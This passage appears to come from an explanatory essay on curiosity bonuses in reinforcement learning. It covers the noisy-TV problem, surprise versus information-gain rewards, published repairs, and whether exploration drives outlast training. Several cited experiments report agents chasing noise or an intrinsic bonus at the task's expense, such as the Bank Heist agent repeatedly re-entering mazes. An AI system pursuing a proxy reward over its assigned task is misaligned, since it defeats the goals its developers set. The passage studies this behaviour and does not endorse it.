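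The bonus would be the same if someone took the watering can away. A count depends on how often the agent has seen something, and a prediction error depends on how far its expectation was from the result. Neither formula includes the plant, the can or any decision the agent will make afterwards. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these bonuses as encouraging exploration "independent of task success". For the plant-caring agent, by contrast, removing the can would reduce the value of a look from 1.4 to zero.

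## Why do some curious agents get stuck watching noise?

A bonus for failed predictions helps an agent explore only if most of those failures involve things the agent can still learn. Some things stay unpredictable no matter how much the agent learns, and it can keep earning the bonus by watching them. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a television that constantly shows random pictures. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as a reward. He soon noticed the problem and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

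### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

An agent can remove epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data, but aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data it collects. For an agent that has never opened the hatch, uncertainty about how often the soil is dry is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether it will be dry tomorrow is aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty can still matter a great deal to an agent's goal. For example, whether the soil is dry on a given day matters to the agent that cares about the plant.

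The size of a prediction error doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain this with a formula that splits the average error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the random spread of the outcomes. Bias is the error that would remain if the predictions were averaged over many training runs on different experience, for example because the network is too simple. Variance is how much the prediction depends on the particular experience the predictor got. It generally shrinks as experience accumulates, so a curious agent should seek situations where it is high. But the algorithm measures only the total error, which can be large because of noise or bias alone.

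To see how strong the attraction can be, we can measure surprise in bits. An observation to which the agent gave probability p earns

surprise = −log₂ p

Suppose a screen next to the hatch shows one of 16 equally likely pictures each time the agent looks. Each look earns the agent 4 bits, even after it has learned everything there is to know about the screen. A fixed fact, such as whether there is a drain under the plant, can earn it bits only once, because the answer never changes. If the agent thinks yes and no are equally likely, finding out earns 1 bit. If it already leans one way, finding out earns less than 1 bit on average.

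The table shows the average total surprise for an agent that already knows the odds for the soil and the screen.

| Number of looks | Fixed yes-or-no fact | Soil behind the hatch | Screen with 16 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 4 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 8.8 bits | 40 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 88 bits | 400 bits |

If every look carries the same penalty, an agent that seeks only surprise will choose the screen every time. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for surprise seeks out the most random events it can find. Even if it has a perfect model of its world, its expected reward is the entropy, or average surprise, of whatever happens next. They add that events the agent fails to predict for other reasons, such as missing information, can also attract it.

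### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. An agent without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a bonus for prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time.

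The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically. However, when they ran the experiment for long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

The television was therefore a powerful distraction, but it did not always trap agents permanently. The reward for reaching the goal probably helped them escape, because any agent that found the goal a few times had something else to learn from. An observer who saw only a successful agent's final behaviour could not tell how much time it had spent changing channels.

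### Noise that the agent controls

Burda and colleagues tested two ways of summarising the images: a fixed random network and the inverse-dynamics features that Pathak and colleagues had designed to ignore things like leaves moving in a breeze. The television slowed agents that used either method.

Inverse-dynamics features exclude the leaves because leaves don't help the network infer the agent's last action. But the features do include noise that the agent causes, such as the changing picture on a television it controls with a remote. If the picture has just changed, the agent probably pressed the button. The encoder summarises the images before and after the action separately, so the network can detect the change only if each summary contains something about the picture on the screen. The forward model must then predict which picture comes next, which it can't do.

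Random network distillation should do better, since its predictor only has to copy a fixed network's output for the current image. This works for a screen with 16 pictures, because the predictor soon learns all 16 and the bonus fades. But a screen of 10 by 10 black or white dots can show about 10³⁰ pictures, so an agent will almost never see the same one twice. If the predictor can't learn to copy the fixed network on such pictures in general, the agent keeps getting a novelty bonus for each new one.

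*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a three-dimensional maze where the agent searched for a red box. The agent carried a television that it could choose to watch at any time, and watching replaced its view with a new image of white noise. Random network distillation performed poorly, and worse than the same learning algorithm without any bonus. When the researchers measured the bonus at seven moments in an episode, it was highest for the noise, above both the walls and the red box.

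Le and colleagues then added a memory of past surprises. The agent's bonus depended on how badly this memory reconstructed the latest surprise, so the agent got little for a large surprise of a familiar kind. With the memory, random network distillation scored about 0.9, an improvement of around 25%, while the agent without a bonus scored 0.85. The agent with the memory still got a higher bonus for noise than for anything else they measured.

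Le and colleagues found a similar attraction in tasks without a television. In a small grid world where the agent had to cross lava, the agent without a bonus scored 78 on average, and the one with random network distillation scored 25, although its results varied widely between runs. They attribute the lower score to vivid, hard-to-predict situations near the lava, which attracted the agents and killed them.

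### Ideal agents get hooked too

A better predictor would not solve the problem. Noise distracts entropy-seeking agents even when they are idealised, meaning that they consider a whole list of possible environments and update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. This result, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2013 analysis by Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also cites. An agent that seeks information gain does not have this problem.

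*AIXIjs* shows where the confusion arises. The agent calculates the probability of an observation e by averaging over the environments it considers possible:

P(e) = sum over environments of (weight of the environment × probability of e in that environment)

An observation can have a low probability because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environments are noisy. The entropy-seeking agents' rewards depend only on that probability, whatever its cause. One of them, the Shannon agent, gets a reward of −log P(e), the surprise calculated above. Another, the Square agent, gets −P(e), which is −1 for an observation it was certain of and −1/16 for each picture on the screen, so it also prefers the screen. The Kullback-Leibler agent seeks information gain, and its reward is the reduction in the entropy of its beliefs about the environment. Once it knows how the screen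 works, another picture doesn't change those beliefs, so it gets no reward for watching.

In a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, all these agents have good reason to look at the same things. Each possible environment either guarantees an observation or rules it out, so an agent can be uncertain about an observation only if it is unsure which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that seeking entropy and seeking information coincide in this case. An experimenter who tests agents only in deterministic worlds therefore can't tell the two drives apart.

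The thesis behind *AIXIjs* tested the difference in a demonstration called "Hooked on noise". The agents started next to a noisy tile in a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. The tile produced so many different observations, all equally likely, that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find elsewhere. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally.

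This maze was designed to trap the entropy-seekers, so it doesn't show how often such traps occur in practice. But these agents reason about probabilities far better than any trained network, so the fault lies in what they are rewarded for.

### Subtracting the noise

One way to repair a prediction-error bonus is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a network with two outputs. One predicts the next observation and the other predicts how far the actual observation is likely to be from that prediction, expressed as a variance. During training, the network can reduce its penalty for an error by predicting a high variance, but a high variance brings a penalty of its own. It therefore does best to predict a high variance only where it regularly makes large errors. The agent earns

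intrinsic reward = (actual − predicted)² − η × predicted variance

averaged over all the pixels, where η sets how much noise to subtract.

In the soil example, 1 means dry and 0 means moist. After many mornings, the network predicts 0.3, with a variance of 0.21. With η = 1, the agent earns 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28 on a dry day and 0.09 − 0.21 = −0.12 on a moist day. Dry days occur three times in ten, so the average is zero. An agent with only this bonus would eventually stop giving anything up to open the hatch, while an agent that cared about the plant and about saving water would keep opening it.

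The researchers first checked the method on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by an identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the corrected bonus became about equal for both. In grid worlds with four or six rooms, an ordinary curious agent visited far fewer places when it could switch on a noisy display. The display had almost no effect on the agent with the corrected bonus.

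They also added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame of the game with random photographs. Random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity explored better than the corrected bonus, which worked on raw pixels, until this action was added. The corrected bonus then did best because the other two methods got stuck watching the photographs.

The Atari game Bank Heist contains an unintended trap for curious agents. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another, the banks move to random places. An agent trained only on inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to drive in and out over and over while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Banks occasionally appeared right on top of the car,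 which scored points, so the agent's score rose while the share of the maze it explored fell sharply. Someone who watched the score would have concluded that the agent wanted to rob banks, though it had never received any reward for doing so. When the researchers subtracted the noise, the car covered more of the maze and scored poorly.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to subtract only noise. The variance estimates may also be unreliable in the unfamiliar places that a curious agent is supposed to explore.

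### Predicting with hindsight

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the noise. They illustrate their idea with a bet on a hidden die. You bet on 6 and lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but afterwards you can work out that the die must have landed on a number from 1 to 5, which fully explains it. Your failure to predict the loss therefore doesn't mean you have anything left to learn about the game. But if you didn't know the rules, you couldn't have worked out what the die had done, and playing again might teach you something.

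The method turns this into a reward in two steps. After each event, a network called the generator summarizes whatever was unpredictable about it, and this summary plays the role of the die. A second network, the reconstructor, then uses the earlier situation, the action and the summary to reconstruct what happened. The agent gets a bonus when the reconstruction is poor.

If the summary contained the whole outcome, the reconstruction would always be perfect and the agent would never receive a bonus, even for discoveries. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a second term, which grows when the summary is statistically related to the earlier situation and the action. Training reduces this term, which pushes the summary to contain only the unpredictable part of the outcome. They prove that under ideal conditions the whole bonus falls to zero once the agent has learned how its world works, however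 noisy that world is.

They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a successful curiosity method based on prediction errors, and tested it in a maze where the agent could see only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around it. Four blocks lay along the way, with a marker behind each to record the agent's progress. The agents' only reward was their bonus.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | BYOL-Explore with hindsight |
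|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches all four markers | Reaches all four, then loses interest | Reaches all four |
| Blocks move at random | Rarely gets past the second marker | Explores the whole maze | Explores the whole maze |
| Random pixels over a quarter of views | Does worse than with moving blocks | Does worse than with moving blocks | Takes slightly longer, but does just as well |
| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Chooses to do nothing, endlessly | Does much worse | Does as well as without noise |

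The last row shows again that noise is much harder to resist when the agent controls it. When the noise appeared at random, the random network distillation agent still had a clear view three-quarters of the time, but with control of the noise it could cover its view at any time.

Jarrett and colleagues also tested Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With curiosity as its only reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so adding hindsight didn't make ordinary exploration worse. These comparisons used three runs per method.

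Their results on Bank Heist are harder to interpret. They report that BYOL-Explore got caught in the game's natural trap and scored badly, but scored much better with hindsight. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found the opposite, with the trapped agent scoring well and the repaired one poorly. The two teams used different curiosity methods, so both findings may be correct, but together they make the score in this game an unreliable measure of whether an agent is exploring or watching noise.

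### What watching noise reveals about an agent

If an agent keeps giving something up to watch noise, that is good evidence that it has a drive for novelty or surprise. Suppose the screen beside the hatch keeps showing random pictures, and the agent gives up 1.2 each time it looks. The pictures have nothing to do with the soil, and once an agent that cares only about the plant and saving water has learned this, it has no reason to look again.

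The observer needs to give the agent time to learn that the pictures are useless, since its first few looks might be a sensible attempt to find out. The noise must also bring no other benefit, unlike in Bank Heist, where it came with points. Finally, the noise has to suit the drive being tested. An agent that seeks surprise can keep watching a screen with 16 pictures forever, but one that seeks novelty will lose interest once it has seen them all many times.

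An agent's goal is much harder to infer when it ignores the screen than when it keeps watching. Suppose an observer starts with three equally plausible explanations for an agent's looks through the hatch: it cares about the plant, it seeks surprise, or it has a kind of curiosity that avoids noise. A surprise-seeker would keep watching the screen with probability 0.9, and each of the other two kinds of agent would do so with probability 0.05. If the agent keeps watching, the probability that it seeks surprise rises from one-third to 90%. If it ignores the screen, that probability falls to 5%, but the other two explanations are still equally likely, at 47.5% each.

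So if an agent ignores noise, we can rule out little except the simplest kinds of curiosity. An agent trained with either repair could walk past the screen and still open every unfamiliar hatch, without caring about any of the plants inside.

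## Does rewarding information gain make an agent seek only what it can learn?

Developers can reward an agent for what it learns from an observation, instead of repairing a surprise bonus. Random pictures then bring no reward once the agent knows they are random, which is why the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored the noisy tile. But trained networks can only approximate such a reward, and what the agent seeks depends on which of its beliefs the reward covers.

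### How much an observation teaches

Suppose an agent is uncertain about some fact θ, such as how often the soil is dry. Its prior, p(θ), is its belief before it looks. Its posterior, p(θ | o), is its belief after it makes observation o. The information gain measures how far the belief has moved:

information gain = sum over θ of p(θ | o) × log₂ [p(θ | o) / p(θ)]

The gain is zero if the belief stays the same and positive if it changes. An agent that is deciding whether to look doesn't yet know what it will see, so it averages the gain over the possible observations, weighting each by its probability. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this average is a difference between two entropies:

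expected information gain = H(o) − average over θ of H(o | θ)

H(o) is how unpredictable the observation is now, and H(o | θ) is how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew θ. Noise adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out. The table applies the formula to what the plant-tending agent could look at, with all figures in bits.

| What the agent looks at | Unpredictability now | Unpredictability if it knew the rules | Expected gain about the rules |
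|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a drain under the plant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soil that is dry either 3 or 7 days in ten | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Soil that the agent knows is dry 3 days in ten | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Screen with 16 random pictures | 4 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that seeks information about the rules would look for the drain. In the second row, the agent considers two rules for the soil equally likely. It learns little from one look because both rules allow dry and moist days. However often it looks, its total expected gain can't exceed 1 bit, its initial uncertainty about the rule.

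Caron and colleagues prove that information gain about the fixed rules of an environment approaches zero as the agent gathers experience, provided that its initial beliefs don't exclude the true rules and some technical conditions hold. The agent's total reward then approaches the task reward alone, so the bonus for information gain eventually stops pulling it away from the task.

Information gain can fade slowly. For one family of models, it shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and an action, and α measures how smooth the rules are. With α = 2, halving the gain takes 8 times as many observations in two dimensions and 128 times as many in ten.

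### Approximations for neural networks

Calculating the exact posterior is rarely feasible. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* considers an ideal information-seeking agent that allows for every computable environment. It shows that a program can approach near-optimal behaviour for this agent through successive guesses, but cannot determine when a guess is good enough. Practical methods therefore use substitutes.

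Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced one of these substitutes, VIME, in 2016, and Caron and colleagues credit them with the first bonus of this kind. VIME predicts the next state with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The method is variational, meaning that it restricts these distributions to a simple form that training can adjust. After each step, the agent earns a bonus based on how far the new observation moves the distributions. Calculating the bonus requires an update for every observation, and the agent can do this only after it has acted, which makes planning harder.

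Another approach trains several networks on the agent's experience and rewards the agent for going where they disagree:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

This is the formula for expected information gain, with the networks in place of the possible rules. If one network predicts dry soil with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, their disagreement is 0.12 bits, as in the table. If every network predicts that the 16 pictures are equally likely, their disagreement is zero. The agent can calculate the disagreement before it looks, so it can use it to plan.

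Caron and colleagues illustrate the difference between disagreement and unpredictability with a curve-fitting task in which the data were noisiest in the middle. The networks had plenty of data there, and each predicted a wide spread of values. Because their predictions were similar, the estimated information gain stayed low. Disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty, however. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions will agree, and the agent will get no reward for correcting it.

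### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's old proposal to reward improvement in predictions avoids the posterior altogether. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* develops it into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, partly because of evidence that people track their own progress when they explore. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation, and it updates this model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the prediction errors in each situation typically were before the latest update. The agent earns

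intrinsic reward = expected error before the update − actual error after it

where each error is the logarithm of the mean squared error. If the agent is learning, its new errors are smaller than the error model expects, and the reward is positive. If it is watching noise, updates don't help and the reward averages zero.

The soil behaves like noise here. An agent that has learned to predict 0.3 still has a squared error of 0.49 on dry days and 0.09 on moist days. The error model predicts the average of the natural logarithms of these errors, about −1.90. The agent therefore receives a reward of −1.19 on a dry day and 0.51 on a moist one, which average to zero over many days. As with Mavor-Parker and colleagues' corrected bonus, the agent has no lasting reason to open the hatch.

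A simpler method would compare the old and new models' errors on the latest observation, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that this comparison can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. If the reward uses the expected error instead, then under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, it is at least proportional to information gain and is zero exactly when information gain is zero. The paper calls this reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the lower bound doesn't show that the reward always increases with information gain.

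The method did well in noisy experiments. On the pairs of handwritten digits that Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used, its rewards for predictable and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Their own corrected bonus took about 400 steps and favoured the random pairs for part of that time. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using the new method visited more places than agents using the other methods when a wall showed random pixels (1,434 on average) and when the view changed to a random photograph whenever the agent stood idle (1,340). Without noise, agents rewarded for getting far from what they had already seen visited the most places, at 1,276.

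The downside of resisting noise was clearer in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of its real observation.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
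| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Corrected prediction-error bonus | 33.0% | 13.2% |

With noise, learning progress ranked first, but its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points. Without noise, ensemble disagreement and inverse-dynamics curiosity both covered much more.

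Learning progress also got the best score in four of six Atari comparisons. In Space Invaders, noise reduced its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed more than 40 million to match them. Its bonus shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new area.

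### The alarm environment

An agent can ignore noise and still miss the best evidence available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) investigates this by finding the policies that earn the most from each reward in a very simple environment. Its results don't show what a network trained on the same rewards would learn to do.

A machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. In play mode, it doesn't learn this at the start, but it can keep pressing buttons that change a digit on the display. The display also shows a colour that varies at random. The agent already knows how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in either mode.

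Inspection provides strictly better evidence than play. An agent that inspects hears the same alarm and can use the known rule to generate display readings just like those it would have seen in play mode. If it plays instead, it can't work out what answer the inspection would have given, because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence. No method of guessing that answer is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss in every possible world.

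| Reward | What earns it | What the best policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | Rare observations | Skip inspection, if the reward covers 64 steps or more |
| Shannon and Square rewards | Observations that are hard to predict | Skip inspection |
| Empowerment | Being able to influence a later observation | Skip inspection |
| Information gain and Brier reward | Reduced uncertainty about the alarm | Inspect, if the reward is discounted |
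| Hellinger and Absolute rewards | The size of each change in belief | Inspect |

The count bonus favours play because an agent that inspects then sees almost nothing but a blank display, and empowerment favours it because the buttons still change the digit. Other objectives fail in separate examples. For instance, an agent that maximises the variety of its actions and their results takes the informative action only one time in three.

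With any discounting of later rewards, inspecting earns the agent more for information gain than playing does. Without discounting, the two earn the same. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, because it assigns a probability of one half to the alarm being silent and, if the alarm does sound, treats each possible delay as half as likely as the one before. Inspecting provides 1 bit immediately. An agent that doesn't inspect still gains the full 2 bits by listening, since it either hears the alarm or grows more confident that it never will.

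After ten silent checks, an agent that skipped the inspection is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, so it has lost little on average. It still fails the paper's test, because it must answer reliably in every possible world, including those in which the alarm rings extremely late.

### When learning slowly pays more

Rewarding an agent for each change in belief can also make it favour a longer series of changes over more evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows this with four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can see all four immediately, or it can see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. The table shows the agent's total rewards for each option, without discounting.

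| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The Absolute reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all 16 combinations. Seeing one bit rules out half of the remaining combinations. Their probabilities fall by a total of 0.5 and the others rise by the same total, so each bit seen separately earns 1. Seeing all four bits at once raises the probability of the true combination from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the others by the same total, which earns only 1.88. An agent maximising this reward would therefore see three bits one at a time, earning 3, rather than all four at once. The Hellinger reward, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, has the same flaw. Under either reward, the agent would still choose the slower option if each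 step of delay reduced a reward by up to 10%.

Information gain doesn't have this problem, because its expected total depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and the end. The same is true of the Brier reward, which adds up squared changes in probability.

These two rewards reliably favour better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each some initial probability, and later rewards count in full. If one policy then provides strictly better evidence than another, it earns strictly more reward. If some policy provides all the evidence that any other could, only policies that do so earn the maximum reward.

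The guarantee can extend to infinitely many worlds, but one condition is that whenever a series of worlds approaches a limit, the agent must consider that limit possible too. The alarm environment breaks this condition. As the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which the alarm never rings after an inspection, and the environment excludes that world.

The paper also constructs a score that favours better evidence for any set of possible worlds, but proves that no algorithm can calculate it in general. In a small planning study, a simplified version beat the Brier reward in 18 of 22 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark showed no wins over Brier, so any practical advantage is still uncertain.

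### When the hidden state keeps changing

Whether the alarm will ring is a fixed fact, and the proof that information gain fades also concerns fixed rules. But developers can also apply the formula to the current hidden state, and if that state keeps changing, the gain doesn't fade.

Once the agent knows how often the soil is dry, it earns nothing by looking if the reward is only for information about the rules. If the reward is for information about the current state, the agent earns 0.88 bits each day by looking, because that removes all its uncertainty about today's soil.

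If the curious agent earns a reward of 2 per bit, each look earns it 1.76. Opening the hatch subtracts 1.2, leaving a gain of 0.56 on the thousandth morning as on the first. The agent that cares about the plant and about saving water gains 0.20 from each look. Both agents therefore open the hatch every morning, and neither will give up any reward to watch a screen it knows is random. So an observer can't rule out curiosity because an agent ignores noise and never gets bored, although taking away the watering can would distinguish these two agents.

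The two agents can look alike even when the soil changes slowly. Suppose the soil gets a new random draw on only one night in five and otherwise stays the same. After seeing moist soil, the agent has 0.33 bits of uncertainty the next morning. If it doesn't look, this grows to 0.49 bits on the second morning and 0.60 on the third. An agent that seeks information about the current state may therefore wait a few days between looks, which would seem like sensible plant care because the risk of dry soil is growing too.

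Whether such an agent ignores noise depends on how it models the world. If it treats each picture as something the screen generates at the moment of looking, the picture reveals nothing about the state of the world, and the gain is zero. But if it models the screen as already showing a particular picture before it looks, that picture is a hidden state too. Each look then yields 4 bits, so the agent prefers the screen to the soil. An observer who doesn't know how the agent represents the screen can't predict whether it will ignore the noise.

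### Curiosity in active inference

Active inference, the model from neuroscience that Levine compares with expected utility, includes information gain in the agent's objective from the start. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, write as

expected free energy = −(epistemic value) − (pragmatic value)

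Epistemic value is the agent's expected information gain about whatever it is uncertain of. Pragmatic value, also called extrinsic value, is the expected log probability of its future observations under its preferences. "Preferring" an observation here means giving it a high probability.

Because both terms are logarithms of probabilities, the agent can trade knowledge against what it wants. Preferring a living plant to a dead one by 10 bits means giving it 1,024 times the probability. The preferences in this formula concern observations, so the agent has an observation-based goal, but a designer could define them over the plant itself. If each unit of gain or loss in the plant example were worth one bit, looking would be worth 1.4 bits for better watering and 0.88 bits for the knowledge, or 2.28 bits in total. The agent would still care about the plant, but it would give up more to look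 than its concern for the plant and for saving water could justify.

Epistemic value can include information gain about both fixed rules and current hidden states. Tinker and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call gain about the hidden states "salience" and gain about the rules "novelty". Visit counts measure a different kind of novelty.

Tinker and colleagues built a reinforcement learning agent that is rewarded for information gain. Its network forms an internal summary of the agent's situation, as a probability distribution, before and after each observation, and the agent earns a bonus for the difference between the two. If the summary already allows for random noise, seeing the noise needn't change it.

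They tested this in simulated mazes with 360 agents of each type. In one maze, a nearby exit always gave a reward of 1, while a farther one behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. In some runs, walls near the nearby exit changed colour at random at every step. In those runs, agents rewarded for prediction errors chose the better exit significantly less often, and some went round in circles watching the walls. The changing colours did not worsen the performance of agents rewarded for changes in their internal summaries.

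This supports the claim that such agents can resist noise, but the maze experiments didn't test whether the agents keep checking a fact that changes. Tinker and colleagues also found their settings by extensive trial and error, and they warn that it can be hard to choose settings that make the agent ignore useless noise.

An agent may not need to calculate information gain each time it acts. Tinker and colleagues point out that training can produce a policy that seeks information on average without representing the agent's uncertainty when choosing an action. Researchers call these policies epistemic habits, and Tinker and colleagues compare them to watching a certain news channel every evening to find out what happened that day.

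## What remains of the drive once training ends?

A curiosity bonus is part of training, and developers normally switch it off when they deploy an agent. The deployed agent is a frozen policy, a network whose weights no longer change and which receives no reward, so it may seem odd to call it curious.

We can say that a trained agent has a "drive" in the same sense that we can say an agent cares about a plant. Training with a bonus made some actions more frequent, and the weights that produce those actions remain after the bonus is removed. A frozen policy has an exploration drive if it still gives something up for new, surprising or informative observations that cannot help with its task. Whether such a drive remains after training with a bonus depends largely on what the network can remember and whether the agent was still earning the bonus when training stopped.

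### What the network can remember

A memoryless network chooses each action from its current observation alone. If a closed hatch always looks the same, the network is as likely to open it the thousandth time as the first. It therefore cannot seek novelty as such. It can only keep fixed preferences for things that often led to something new during training, perhaps doors or one end of a corridor. A network with memory can respond to what it has already seen.

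Suppose the plant-tending agent has no watering can and trains in one-week episodes. It earns 2/√N for its Nth look that week, and each look still subtracts 1.2. As with the earlier count bonus, only the first two looks earn more than they subtract, so the best plan is to look twice a week, for a total gain of 1.01. A network with memory can learn this plan, but a memoryless network has no record of whether it has already looked. The best it can do is open the hatch each morning with a probability of about 36%, for an average gain of 0.84 a week.

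If the developers now freeze both networks, each look lowers reward by 1.2 and brings no benefit, but neither network can learn this. The network with memory will still look twice at the start of each week and then stop. The memoryless network will keep looking on about a third of mornings indefinitely.

In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with memory on a bonus that restarts in this way. The agent stores a summary of each observation in the episode and earns more when its current observation resembles few of the stored ones. In one experiment, every episode took place in a new random maze whose walls changed colour at each step, and the bonus was the only reward. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often by a few dozen steps, to reach somewhere it had not been.

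Every maze was new, so the agent couldn't have memorised a route. But its path doesn't prove that the network kept a record of the places it had visited, because a simple rule such as keeping a wall on the left would produce a similar path in many mazes.

The network also received its latest bonus as an input. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did this because a bonus that depends on earlier visits can vary in ways the agent can't detect from its current situation, which makes learning harder. Comparing an observation with stored ones requires no training, so a deployed agent could keep receiving the bonus. If an operator removed it, the agent might behave differently simply because it had lost an input it relied on.

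Even a network with memory may learn to follow particular cues. Pathak and colleagues took a Super Mario agent that had learned the first level from curiosity alone and ran it on later levels without further training. It did well on the third level, which takes place in daylight like the first, but badly on the second, which takes place at night. They suspect the change in lighting explains the difference, so the agent's behaviour seems to have depended on familiar scenery. We can't tell from the distance it covered whether it lacked the skill to get through the dark level or the drive to explore it.

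### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that return

A bonus that fades over the whole of training should leave less of the drive behind than one that restarts every episode. If the algorithm never reset its count of looks through the hatch, the ten-thousandth look would earn a bonus of only 0.02. Without a watering can, each look would lower the agent's reward by almost 1.2, and further training would discourage looking. Caron and colleagues recommend bonuses that fade to zero because a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from what is best for the task.

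A bonus for exploration can still influence an agent after the bonus has faded. Many agents learn by estimating how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that a bonus for reaching a new place persists in this estimate. Agents therefore tend to explore too much and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

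Suppose the agent estimates the value of a look at 0.80 when the bonus drops to zero, and each further look moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the true value of −1.2. The estimate turns negative after the fifth look. If training ends before then, the agent will keep looking indefinitely, because its estimate no longer changes.

Exploration can also last a long time in practice. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* reports that agents with a count-based bonus "seem to 'never stop exploring'". The evidence is that separate runs made progress at very different times. These agents were still training, so the observation doesn't show how they would behave once their weights were frozen.

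The bonus in *Never Give Up* does not fade. A place the agent has visited thousands of times earns as much as a new one if both are equally unfamiliar within the current episode. A second factor measures novelty over the whole of training, but it only multiplies the bonus by between 1 and 5, so it never makes the bonus smaller. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy will always be partly driven by this bonus and that the exploratory behaviour is hard to turn off.

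Changing surroundings can renew a novelty bonus that would otherwise fade. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small world where the agent earned reward at the top of the map. At the start of every episode, red dots appeared at random places in a corridor at the bottom. An agent trained with random network distillation kept earning a bonus for the dots' new positions, and it collected less task reward than an agent trained without a bonus.

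### Methods that keep the two motives apart

Some training methods separate exploration from the task so that developers can turn exploration down. These methods could also let an experimenter test how much of a trained agent's information-seeking depends on the exploration bonus.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues train 32 policies in a single network. An extra input specifies the bonus's weight, from 0 to 0.3. At zero, the network is supposed to pursue only the task reward. An experimenter can therefore put the same network in the same situation twice and change only this input.

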